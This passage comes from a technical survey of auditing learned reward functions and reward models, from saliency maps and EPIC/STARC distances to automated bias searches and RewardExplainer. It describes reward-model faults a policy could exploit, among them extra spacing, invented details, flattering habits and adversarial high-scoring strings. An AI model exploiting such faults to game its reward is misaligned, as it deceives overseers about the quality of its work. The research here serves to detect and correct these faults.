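Probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, so they had no labels to fit and used the program's own choices instead. During its search, AlphaZero settles on one line of play and rejects others. For each position, the researchers looked for a vector with few non-zero weights that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move, assuming that these involve ideas AlphaZero had learnt late.

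Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in under 20% of the concept's positions. The earlier version was trained on some of those positions and tested on others. Training on a useful concept's positions should improve its test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

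The second filter measured novelty. The team took activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and checked which set better reconstructed each concept's vector. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining vectors because the activations from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct them consistently better. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors survived both filters.

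Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, among the highest in the world. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. The published percentages imply that the four together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. Individual gains ranged from one more puzzle out of 16 to five more out of 12.

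In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The displaced pawn made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had put the bishop on its natural square. On that concept, the same grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. On another concept, which involved preferring space to material, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and missed one after it.

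The improvement is encouraging, but the design can't show that the players learnt these particular concepts. The puzzles before and after were different and may have varied in difficulty. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, although the test on networks had included that comparison. Grandmasters who had just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may instead have got better at guessing what it would play. The method also produces only a vector and some example positions, without naming the concept, so an expert has to work out what the positions have in common.

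### Saliency maps on learned rewards

AlphaZero's value head predicts the results of games, so anyone can check its predictions against actual results. A learned reward function is harder to check because it stands in for what somebody wants. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They worked in small simulated environments and trained the reward networks directly on the true reward, a much cleaner training signal than human feedback.

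Their main tool was the saliency map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. One version takes the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel. Another blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. They tested the ideas they got from the maps on inputs they constructed by hand.

In the simplest task, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It receives a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function took images from before and after each move as input. The true reward depends on both images, because the agent must now stand where a goal was visible before. But the saliency map showed that the first image had almost no influence on the network's output.

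Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learnt a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. In training the goal vanishes only when the agent covers it, so the two rules always agree. They used three invented inputs to tell the rules apart. With no goal on the grid, the output was close to 1. With two goals and the agent covering one, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

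Another shortcut appeared in Seaquest, an Atari game, where the learned reward depended most on the score display. The displayed score changes at the moment the agent earns a point, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so the network could not use it this way and relied on the ball instead.

So far the maps had done well. They misled when the researchers used them to predict what a policy would learn. In a grid with goals in both corners, the learned reward was badly wrong, giving about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. A policy trained on it still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than anything else and nothing more was needed. When the researchers hid the score in Seaquest, the learned reward became very noisy, as the map had suggested.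 The policy trained on it nonetheless earned 58% as many points as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the score was visible. In Breakout, hiding the score left the learned reward's output unchanged, and the corresponding figure fell from 39% to 35%. (They give no margins of error for these returns.)

A saliency map treats every change in the output as equally important, which is wrong for a reward function because only some changes affect what the agent does. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes every output but leaves the best behaviour the same, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter the agent's behaviour. The false rule on the grid could still be disastrous in another environment. If that environment contained an object that deleted every goal, the learned reward would send the agent straight to it. The researchers had to work out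 this danger themselves from the clue in the saliency map.

### Potential shaping

Scaling is one way for two reward functions to look different and favour the same behaviour. Another is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

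$$r' = r+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait.

In an example with three states, the agent starts in A, can move to B, and from B can reach the goal C, where the episode ends. It can also stay put or go back. The original reward is 1 for reaching C and 0 for every other move. Let $\gamma=0.9$, $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=2$ and $\Phi(C)=0$.

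| Move | Original reward $r$ | Shaped reward $r'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.2 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 |

The best plan for an agent in B is to go to C, although someone who saw only the right-hand column would probably conclude that the designer wanted the agent in B and wanted it to avoid C. Going to C earns −1. Staying in B for ever earns −0.2 at each step, which adds up to −2 after discounting, and going back to A and then through B to C earns −1.19. Under the original reward, the same three plans are worth 1, 0 and 0.81, so going to C is best there too. The change in reward lowers the value of every plan that starts in B by exactly 2, which is the potential of B.

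This always happens, because the added terms cancel along any path. Each step adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state is left, which the agent can't control. So this kind of shaping never changes which behaviour is best, whatever the environment. Other kinds of reward shaping don't guarantee this.

Two reward functions count as equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other. For a language reward model that scores a whole answer in one step, shaping adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

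### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If many reward functions are equivalent, an auditor can read the one that is easiest to understand. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) automates this choice. The method uses gradient descent to search over potentials $\Phi$ and returns the shaped version of a learned reward function that is simplest by a chosen measure. It needs only the reward function's outputs, so the function can be any kind of model.

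The cost is a stand-in for how hard a function is to read. One cost is the average absolute reward, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average absolute difference between the rewards at consecutive steps, which favours smooth changes. Logarithmic versions of both gave similar results.

In the example above, the average absolute reward over the five moves is 1.0 for the shaped function and 0.2 for the original. A third equivalent function has the lowest possible average, 0.076. It gives 0 for moving from A to B and from B to C, and penalties of 0.09 to 0.19 for the other moves. This function is easy to read because it only penalises mistakes, but it is not the original, so simplifying a reward does not necessarily recover the one the designer had in mind.

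Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards they had disguised. On a 10-by-10 grid, they started with a reward of 1 at a goal and added shaping, including a random potential that made a picture of the reward unreadable. The method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path.

Reward functions learnt from data looked worse after simplification. On the grids, they remained noisy whether they came from preference comparisons or from demonstrations. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, simplification noticeably reduced the noise but did not remove it. The method had worked on hand-made shaping in the same task, so the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned rewards. An auditor can therefore use the method to remove the parts of a reward function that potential shaping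 accounts for, which don't change the best policy, and concentrate on the rest.

Shaping is harmless for an agent that finds the best policy, but real training often doesn't find it. Shaping can also make a task much easier or harder to learn, so two equivalent rewards may produce different policies in practice.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The same idea can be used to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which is computed in two steps.

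First, EPIC puts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over actions $A$ and states $S$ and $S'$ that the user draws at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers the reward for every transition out of $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ cancels the change. The term for $s'$ likewise cancels the effect of the potential of $s'$, and the last term removes constants.

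The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

A small distance comes with a guarantee. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B, and someone judges it by reward A. Gleave and colleagues proved that, compared with the best policy for A, it loses at most

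$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of reward A, and $K$ measures how poorly the sample of moves covers what the two policies do, with 1 the best possible value. With $K=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of typical size 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 16, where total returns are around 100. If a policy often makes a move that the sample rarely contains, $K$ becomes large and the guarantee is weak.

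They tested the distance in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives the distance of several reward functions from the true one, measured first on moves sampled from a random agent and then on a mixture of random and expert play. The last column gives the true return of policies trained on each reward, where less negative is better.

| Reward function | Distance, random play | Distance, mixed play | True return |
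|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learnt from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learnt from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learnt from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learnt from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

In the first five rows, distance predicts performance well. Gleave and colleagues built the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It is identical to the true reward except at one spot that random play rarely reaches, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. With the sample from random play, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was therefore smaller than that of either good learned reward. Only the mixed sample revealed the flaw. Gleave and colleagues point out that every method that relies on testing a reward function from the outside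 has this weakness. Policy training, however, is very good at finding such spots.

### Successors to EPIC

EPIC's averages pair states at random, including some that no single move could connect. A learned reward function is not trained on such moves, so its outputs for them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Wulfe and colleagues, raised this objection and proposed a distance called DARD. DARD uses nearly the same formula but draws the next states from the environment's actual behaviour. Unlike EPIC, it came with no bound on the loss.

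Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, objected that EPIC's bound on the loss is proportional to the size of the reward function, which can be much larger than the gap in return between the best and worst policies. Suppose the rewards have typical size 1 but the best and worst policies differ by only 0.1 in total return. A guarantee that the loss is at most 0.1 would then allow the worst policy. They proved that EPIC provides no bound relative to this gap.

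STARC is a family of distances between reward functions. One of them standardises each reward function by averaging over the next states that can actually follow and subtracting the expected future reward under a fixed policy. It then divides each function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees a large loss for some pair of policies.

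Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and checked how closely each distance measure tracked the actual loss. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance cut its correlation to 0.052.

The proofs assume a finite number of states. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance by sampling. They got 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct answer is 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward reversed, but no one could have certified the shaped copy from its estimate of 0.90.

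All these distances also require a reference reward function, but as Michaud and colleagues observe, people learn a reward function precisely when they can't write down the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be right. This may catch random errors, but it won't catch a preference for long answers if every model in the cluster learnt from the same annotators.

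### Reward functions as decision trees

A designer can learn the reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree, instead of interpreting a network afterwards. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to named features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree for driving might first test whether the car has hit something and, if so, give −100. If not, it might test whether the car is within its lane, and so on. A person can explain any score by following the test results down to the leaf.

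Such a tree can learn from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. Once the questions are fixed, the total reward of a stretch is a weighted sum of the leaf values, where each weight is the number of steps spent in that leaf, so the Bradley-Terry loss can fit these values directly. Choosing the questions is harder, because a small change to a threshold moves some steps abruptly from one leaf to another, and gradient descent needs smooth changes.

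A tree small enough to read loses accuracy because it gives every situation in a leaf the same reward. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to a goal, which ranges from 0 to 8 metres. A tree with two equal leaves can be wrong by up to 2, one with four leaves by up to 1, and one with eight by up to 0.5. If the reward is minus the sum of two such distances, a tree that splits each range evenly needs 256 leaves to keep the error within 0.5, while a weighted sum would need two weights. With coarse leaves, the agent also gets no increase in reward for moving closer to the goal until it crosses into the next leaf.

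A designer can instead keep the accurate network and fit a tree to its outputs as an explanation. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos did this in 2019 and used the tree to find which features mattered most, both for single states and overall. The reward used in training loses no accuracy, but the tree only approximates it. Michaud and colleagues warn that the original function may have faults the simplified one lacks. For example, a tree fitted to the Mirage reward on random play would probably have no leaf for the one spot that ruined the policy.

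## Testing large reward models from the outside

A decision tree small enough to read would miss most of what a language reward model with billions of parameters does. Most people who test such a model therefore try to work out what raises or lowers its scores without examining its internals.

### What benchmark accuracy measures

The usual first test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses for which people have decided which responses are better. RewardBench 2, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, is a common choice. Most of its items have a prompt with one good response and three faulty ones, on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following exact instructions. The reward model gets an item right if it gives the good response the highest score, so random scoring would get about 25% of these items right.

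Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points to any response with some irrelevant quirk, and the good response to a benchmark item scores 3 points higher than the best faulty one. The model gets the item right whether or not the faulty responses have the quirk, and if no response in the benchmark has the quirk, the benchmark can't reveal the bias. But when two of a policy's responses are otherwise equally good, training makes the one with the quirk more likely, and the policy can also combine several quirks in one response.

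A benchmark can contain shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict its labels. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in a dataset and write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept a pattern only if it was statistically associated with a label and the association held up on a separate part of the data. They designed the method for text classifiers, but they also ran these steps on RewardBench 2 and found such patterns. A reward model that relies on one of them would get undeserved credit, though finding out whether any model does requires tests on the model itself.

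A reward model can score high on benchmarks and have known faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time, often gives a higher score to text with extra spaces between the words.

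### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, a tester can try every possible one. In 2025, researchers gave ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about twice as many.

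The smallest of the ten models, built on Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" and "hope". A model from the same developer, built on Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest. The bottom of the Gemma-based model's list was full of words for rape and murder, along with "Hitler" and several slurs, while the bottom of the Llama-based model's list was mostly fragments of program code.

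Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.3, close to the lowest score of any token, while its average was −6.8 and "freedom" got 3.4. The name of a group is a bad answer to this question, but so are most words, and "homosexuals" still scored nearly three standard deviations below the average. The researchers suspect that the cause is the training data, where such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses.

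The ten models ranked words in noticeably different orders. To explain why some pairs agreed more than others, the researchers compared the models' developers, sizes, base models and positions on the original RewardBench. Benchmark position and base model together explained most of the variation in agreement ($R^2 = 0.80$), and nearly all of that came from position. After controlling for position, pairs that shared a base model had a correlation only 0.05 higher. This is weak evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, but *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) has since studied the question directly and reports significant differences, which a later section covers.

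The wording of the question also affected the scores. The researchers also asked for the best and the worst thing ever, and compared the scores with dictionaries that rate words from very negative to very positive. In nine of the ten models, scores on the "best" question changed more with a word's rating among positive words than among negative ones. On the "worst" question, this pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few non-committal answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

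Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held for all ten models on the "best" question, but positive words are more common in English. After the researchers allowed for that, the effect was significant in only two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So on the "best" question, most of the apparent preference for common words may have been a preference for positive ones.

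They then compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between models, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs, and 0.29 between models and people, or about 65%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures that the models did not.

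There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the researchers searched for high-scoring ones. They started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped single tokens, using the gradient of the score to choose promising swaps. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, not just its scores. In the small Gemma-based model, the best single token for "greatest" had scored 4.6, and the search found a three-token answer, the word "LIFE" with some formatting, that scored 9.4. For the worst thing ever, an answer that a person would reject at once scored 7.5, among the highest of the long answers. It began "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS !".

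### Changing one thing at a time

Real responses differ in many ways at once, so comparing the scores of two of them rarely reveals what made the difference. A tester can get closer by making two versions of one response that differ in a single attribute. Wang and colleagues define the strength of a reward model's bias towards an attribute $A$ as the average difference in score:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\,y_{A=1})-R(x,\,y_{A=0})\big]$$

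Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_{A=1}$ is a response with the attribute, and $y_{A=0}$ is the same response without it. If adding bold type to three responses changes their scores by +0.6, +0.1 and −0.1, the bias strength is 0.2.

They tested seven kinds of formatting this way in the Skywork model. Only bold type raised the score on a broad mixture of 512 prompts, but lists also raised it strongly on 64 requests for how-to guides. A measured bias therefore depends on the kind of prompt as well as the model, and an average over all prompts can hide it.

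Changing only one attribute of a response is hard. Testers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and a model told to add a friendly opening may also fix a typo or tighten a later sentence. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used three rewriting models from different companies, reasoning that three rewriters are less likely to share side effects. In 2024, David Reber and colleagues proposed rewriting twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions, so that both are subject to the rewriter's side effects. Neither method guarantees that the versions being compared differ only in the intended attribute.

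Edits can also explain a single decision. Junqi Jiang and colleagues developed contrastive explanations for this purpose in 2024, using 15 attributes that they specified in advance. Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B. The method might rewrite A to be less thorough and check whether B now scores higher. If it does, thoroughness was decisive in that comparison; otherwise, thoroughness alone did not decide it. The explanations are easy to understand, but they can only mention the 15 attributes.

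### Telling a fault from chance

A tester who runs many such comparisons will see some scores fall by chance. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test to account for this. For each labelled comparison, they compute the model's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the better response. They then change the text in a way that should not affect which response is better, such as adding typos or emphasis to the prompt or changing the style of the responses, and compute the confidence again.

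Measuring a reward model's confidence can detect damage that measuring accuracy alone would miss. If a disturbance lowers the model's confidence in the correct ranking from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but a slightly larger disturbance would make it wrong.

Suppose that typos lower the confidence in five comparisons by 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, an average of 0.09. If typos had no systematic effect, each change would have been equally likely to be a rise. There are 32 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to five numbers, and only one gives an average as high as 0.09, so the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 32, or about 0.03. With hundreds of comparisons there are too many combinations to list. Reward Auditor therefore draws $B$ of them at random, counts the number $c$ that match or beat the observed result, and reports

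$$p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

The added ones prevent a $p$ of zero and make the test slightly conservative.

A large enough sample makes even a trivial drop statistically significant. Zang and colleagues therefore also compute an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, and reject the model only if $p$ is small and the effect size exceeds a chosen margin. In the example the effect size is about 1.3. However, small drops can have a large effect size if they are consistent. A drop of about 0.01 in every comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has an effect size of 2, higher than that of the much bigger drops in the example. Readers of such an audit therefore need the average drop as well.

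Reward Auditor runs ten kinds of disturbance. If none of them had an effect, ten independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would still produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The standard remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported faults. It sorts the ten $p$-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on up to 0.050. It then finds the last value that is within its limit and reports that test and all those before it. If the four smallest values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.014 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, it reports three faults. The fourth value, 0.03, is below the usual 0.05 threshold but above its limit of 0.020. Reward Auditor uses a version that accounts for groups among the tests.

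All this makes the answers more reliable without widening the questions, because somebody still had to think of the ten disturbances.

### Language models that propose biases

Wang and colleagues used a language model to suggest candidate biases. They count an attribute as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average and a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version of a response with the attribute less than half the time. The judge stands in for a person's opinion of which response is better.

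The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or opinions on political figures:

1. A language model reads several responses to a prompt, along with their scores, and proposes attributes that might be more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, since it might then just list the famous ones.
2. Another step groups similar proposals, about 256 in all, and keeps one from each group.
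3. A rewriting model produces pairs of responses with and without each attribute. The reward model scores them and the judge picks between them.
4. The program keeps the attributes with the best combinations of a high score change and a low rate of approval from the judge.
5. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and the search returns to step 3.

The search found the extra spaces on the topic of political opinions. The table shows the idea's progress through the search, with the change in score and the share of pairs in which the judge picked the version with the attribute.

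| Round | Attribute | Change in score | Judge's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of attributes began with a typo in one of the sampled responses. The first two attributes lowered the score, so neither was a bias. They survived because the judge rated them so poorly, and two rounds later their descendants raised the score.

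On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search produced the hypothesis that the reward model favours a short quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested an attribute they wrote themselves, specific invented details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives the invented version a 93% chance of winning. The judge picked the invented version in only 16% of pairs. A policy trained on this reward model would be strongly rewarded for making things up convincingly. Somebody should read the pairs at the end of a search, since the program's description may be one instance of a wider fault.

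Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, passed a strict filter and reached the final test on new prompts. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Some candidates may not be faults. One was the suggestion that a distressed user who believes in a conspiracy theory might speak to a mental health professional, and many people would want a reward model to favour that.

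The researchers also tested whether repeated rounds work better than proposing all the candidate hypotheses at once and keeping the best. They call this alternative best-of-N, though the term here refers to hypotheses, not responses. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds did best, followed by three and then one. They could run each version only once, and only six topics produced any results, so the ranking could change with more runs. They also tested only one family of reward models, and they acknowledge that a policy might never learn some of these biases because its normal text is so unlike text with features such as triple spacing.

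### RewardExplainer

Wang and colleagues' search produces general statements about a reward model, and explaining a new pair of responses would require more rounds of rewriting. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read two responses and state directly why the reward model scored one higher. The paper does this for three reward models with 1.7 billion to about 8 billion parameters.

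In the first stage of training, GPT-4o writes explanations for a set of scored pairs, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. These explanations are only plausible guesses. In the second stage, the smaller model proposes several explanations for each pair, and a rewriting model tests each one with two edits. It adds the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The smaller model then trains with DPO, using explanations that pass both tests as the preferred examples and the rest as the rejected ones.

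He and colleagues then tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. For FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, the best explainer's statements passed both edit tests 48% of the time. GPT-4o's passed 36% of the time, and contrastive explanations, for which GPT-4o picked the attributes from the fixed list, passed 21% of the time. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The second stage of training raised the best explainer's pass rate from 32%, but more than half of its explanations still failed at least one test.

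The explanations did much better at prediction. Using the same explainer's statements, an evaluator correctly picked the response the reward model had scored higher in 92% of cases, compared with 75% using GPT-4o's statements. An explanation can evidently help identify the higher-scored response even if the score doesn't change when a rewriter edits the feature it names.

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B, another of the three reward models. From explanations of 50 pairs, they identified six tendencies that might lead to reward hacking. Their example is a question about a system whose accuracy was 68% and should now be around 70%, give or take about 2 points. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

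| Habit | What it does to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing again in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate an accuracy level of" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the 68% from the question first |
| Scope broadening | Brings in precision and recall, which nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
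| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "80–90% confidence", a figure that is not in the question |

Some of these are less clearly faults than others. For example, a good answer often needs to state a range of uncertainty, and the objection here is to invented ranges.

To correct the faults, He and colleagues rewrote the rejected response in human comparisons to include one of the habits and left the preferred response unchanged. They then trained each reward model further on these edited comparisons. Since any extra training might help, they also trained a copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary comparison data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a model, and higher scores are better.

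| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before / ordinary data / targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: before / ordinary data / targeted data |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 |

The targeted data improved scores more in every case, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. JudgeBiasBench provides stronger evidence for the targeted data, since FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B made most of their gains there only with it. The Skywork model, the strongest at the start, barely changed. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the three models' scores changed by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.4 points, so the correction did little damage elsewhere.

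### What outside testing misses

The number of possible answers grows too fast with length for any search to cover them all. With 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 16 billion possible two-token answers and about $10^{51}$ ten-token ones. Even the complete search of single-token answers covered only a handful of questions. Wang and colleagues found nothing in 13 of their 20 topics, but the scores don't show whether the reward model was sound on those topics or the search missed its faults.

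Scoring every possible short answer is of limited use if short answers are unrepresentative. Reward models train mostly on full responses, so a single token is an unusual input, and its score may be a poor guide to the score of a paragraph that contains the same word. The low scores for the names of minority groups are a good reason to test for prejudice in the scores of longer answers. A tester could compare answers that are identical except for the group they mention. Until somebody does, it is unclear how well the one-word result holds for longer answers. The token-swapping search does cover longer answers, but it tends to end in gibberish that a policy would be unlikely to write.

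Methods that use a language model to propose biases can find only those the model can detect and describe. In a small trial with planted biases, Wang and colleagues found that the first step worked best when only some of the sampled responses had the attribute. An attribute absent from every sample has to emerge from later variations, as the triple spaces did from a typo. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, it will rate the attribute favorably, and the search will discard a real fault as a harmless preference.

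Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to guide the search for responses that it scores wrongly, so they don't need a list of attributes. This method can find kinds of failure that nobody has named. But it produces individual examples, and Wang and colleagues point out that such examples are hard to turn into a description of a general bias.

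## Tracing a score through the network: attribution, patching and bias directions

Testing from the outside can show that a reward model gives extra points for triple spaces, but not which part of the network adds them. An auditor with the weights can look for that part, and the reward head is the natural place to start because the last step of the computation, $r = w\cdot h + b$, is a plain weighted sum.

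### Splitting the score

Each layer of the network contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token's activation separately. Both blocks add their output to the running total. In a network with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, the final activation at the last token is therefore

$$h = e + \sum_{l=0}^{31}(a_l + m_l)$$

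Here $e$ is the vector for the last token before any layer has run, $a_l$ is what the attention block of layer $l$ adds, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward block adds. Putting this sum in place of $h$ and multiplying out gives

$$r = w\cdot e + \sum_{l=0}^{31}(w\cdot a_l + w\cdot m_l) + b$$

The score is now a sum of 65 terms and a constant. Researchers call this kind of breakdown attribution. If a feed-forward block has a term of 5.6, the block's output, read through the reward head, adds 5.6 points to the score.

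Llama-based models also rescale $h$ before passing it to the head, dividing every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. (They then multiply each entry by a learned constant, which an auditor can fold into $w$.) The split stays exact if the auditor divides every term by that root mean square. But every block affects the root mean square, so changing one block's output also changes all the other terms slightly. Nadaf leaves the rescaling out of the attributions to keep them simple.

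### Where the points enter

Nadaf computed these terms for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using 200 comparisons each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In every category and for both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest terms in at least 192 of the 200 comparisons. On Skywork, the feed-forward blocks just before it were nearly as regular, and the top-ten lists for any two categories had at least nine blocks in common. ArmoRM's lists shared only six to eight. (The library reads ArmoRM's activations through the average direction of its 19 objectives, so the terms only approximate the real score.)

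The library can also apply the reward head to the running total after each layer. On Skywork, the score gap between the better and worse responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. On ArmoRM, this point came earlier, at 64% to 78% depending on the category, and varied much more between comparisons.

Attribution counts only what a block writes directly into the direction that the head reads, so it can't show that Skywork works out which response is better in its last few layers. Suppose that activations have two numbers and the head reads only the first, so $w=(1,0)$. An early block writes $(0,1)$ for a polite response and $(0,0)$ for a rude one. A late block multiplies the second number by 3 and adds the result to the first. The polite response scores 3 and the rude one 0. Attribution gives the late block all 3 points and the early block none, even though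 the late block would have added nothing without the early block's output.

### Activation patching

To find out how a block affects the score, an auditor has to change the block's output. Activation patching does this with a pair of responses. The auditor runs the worse response and saves its activations, then reruns the better response with one block's output replaced by the saved one and measures how far the score drops. In the two-number example, patching either block lowers the score by 3, whereas attribution gave the early block 0 and the late block 3.

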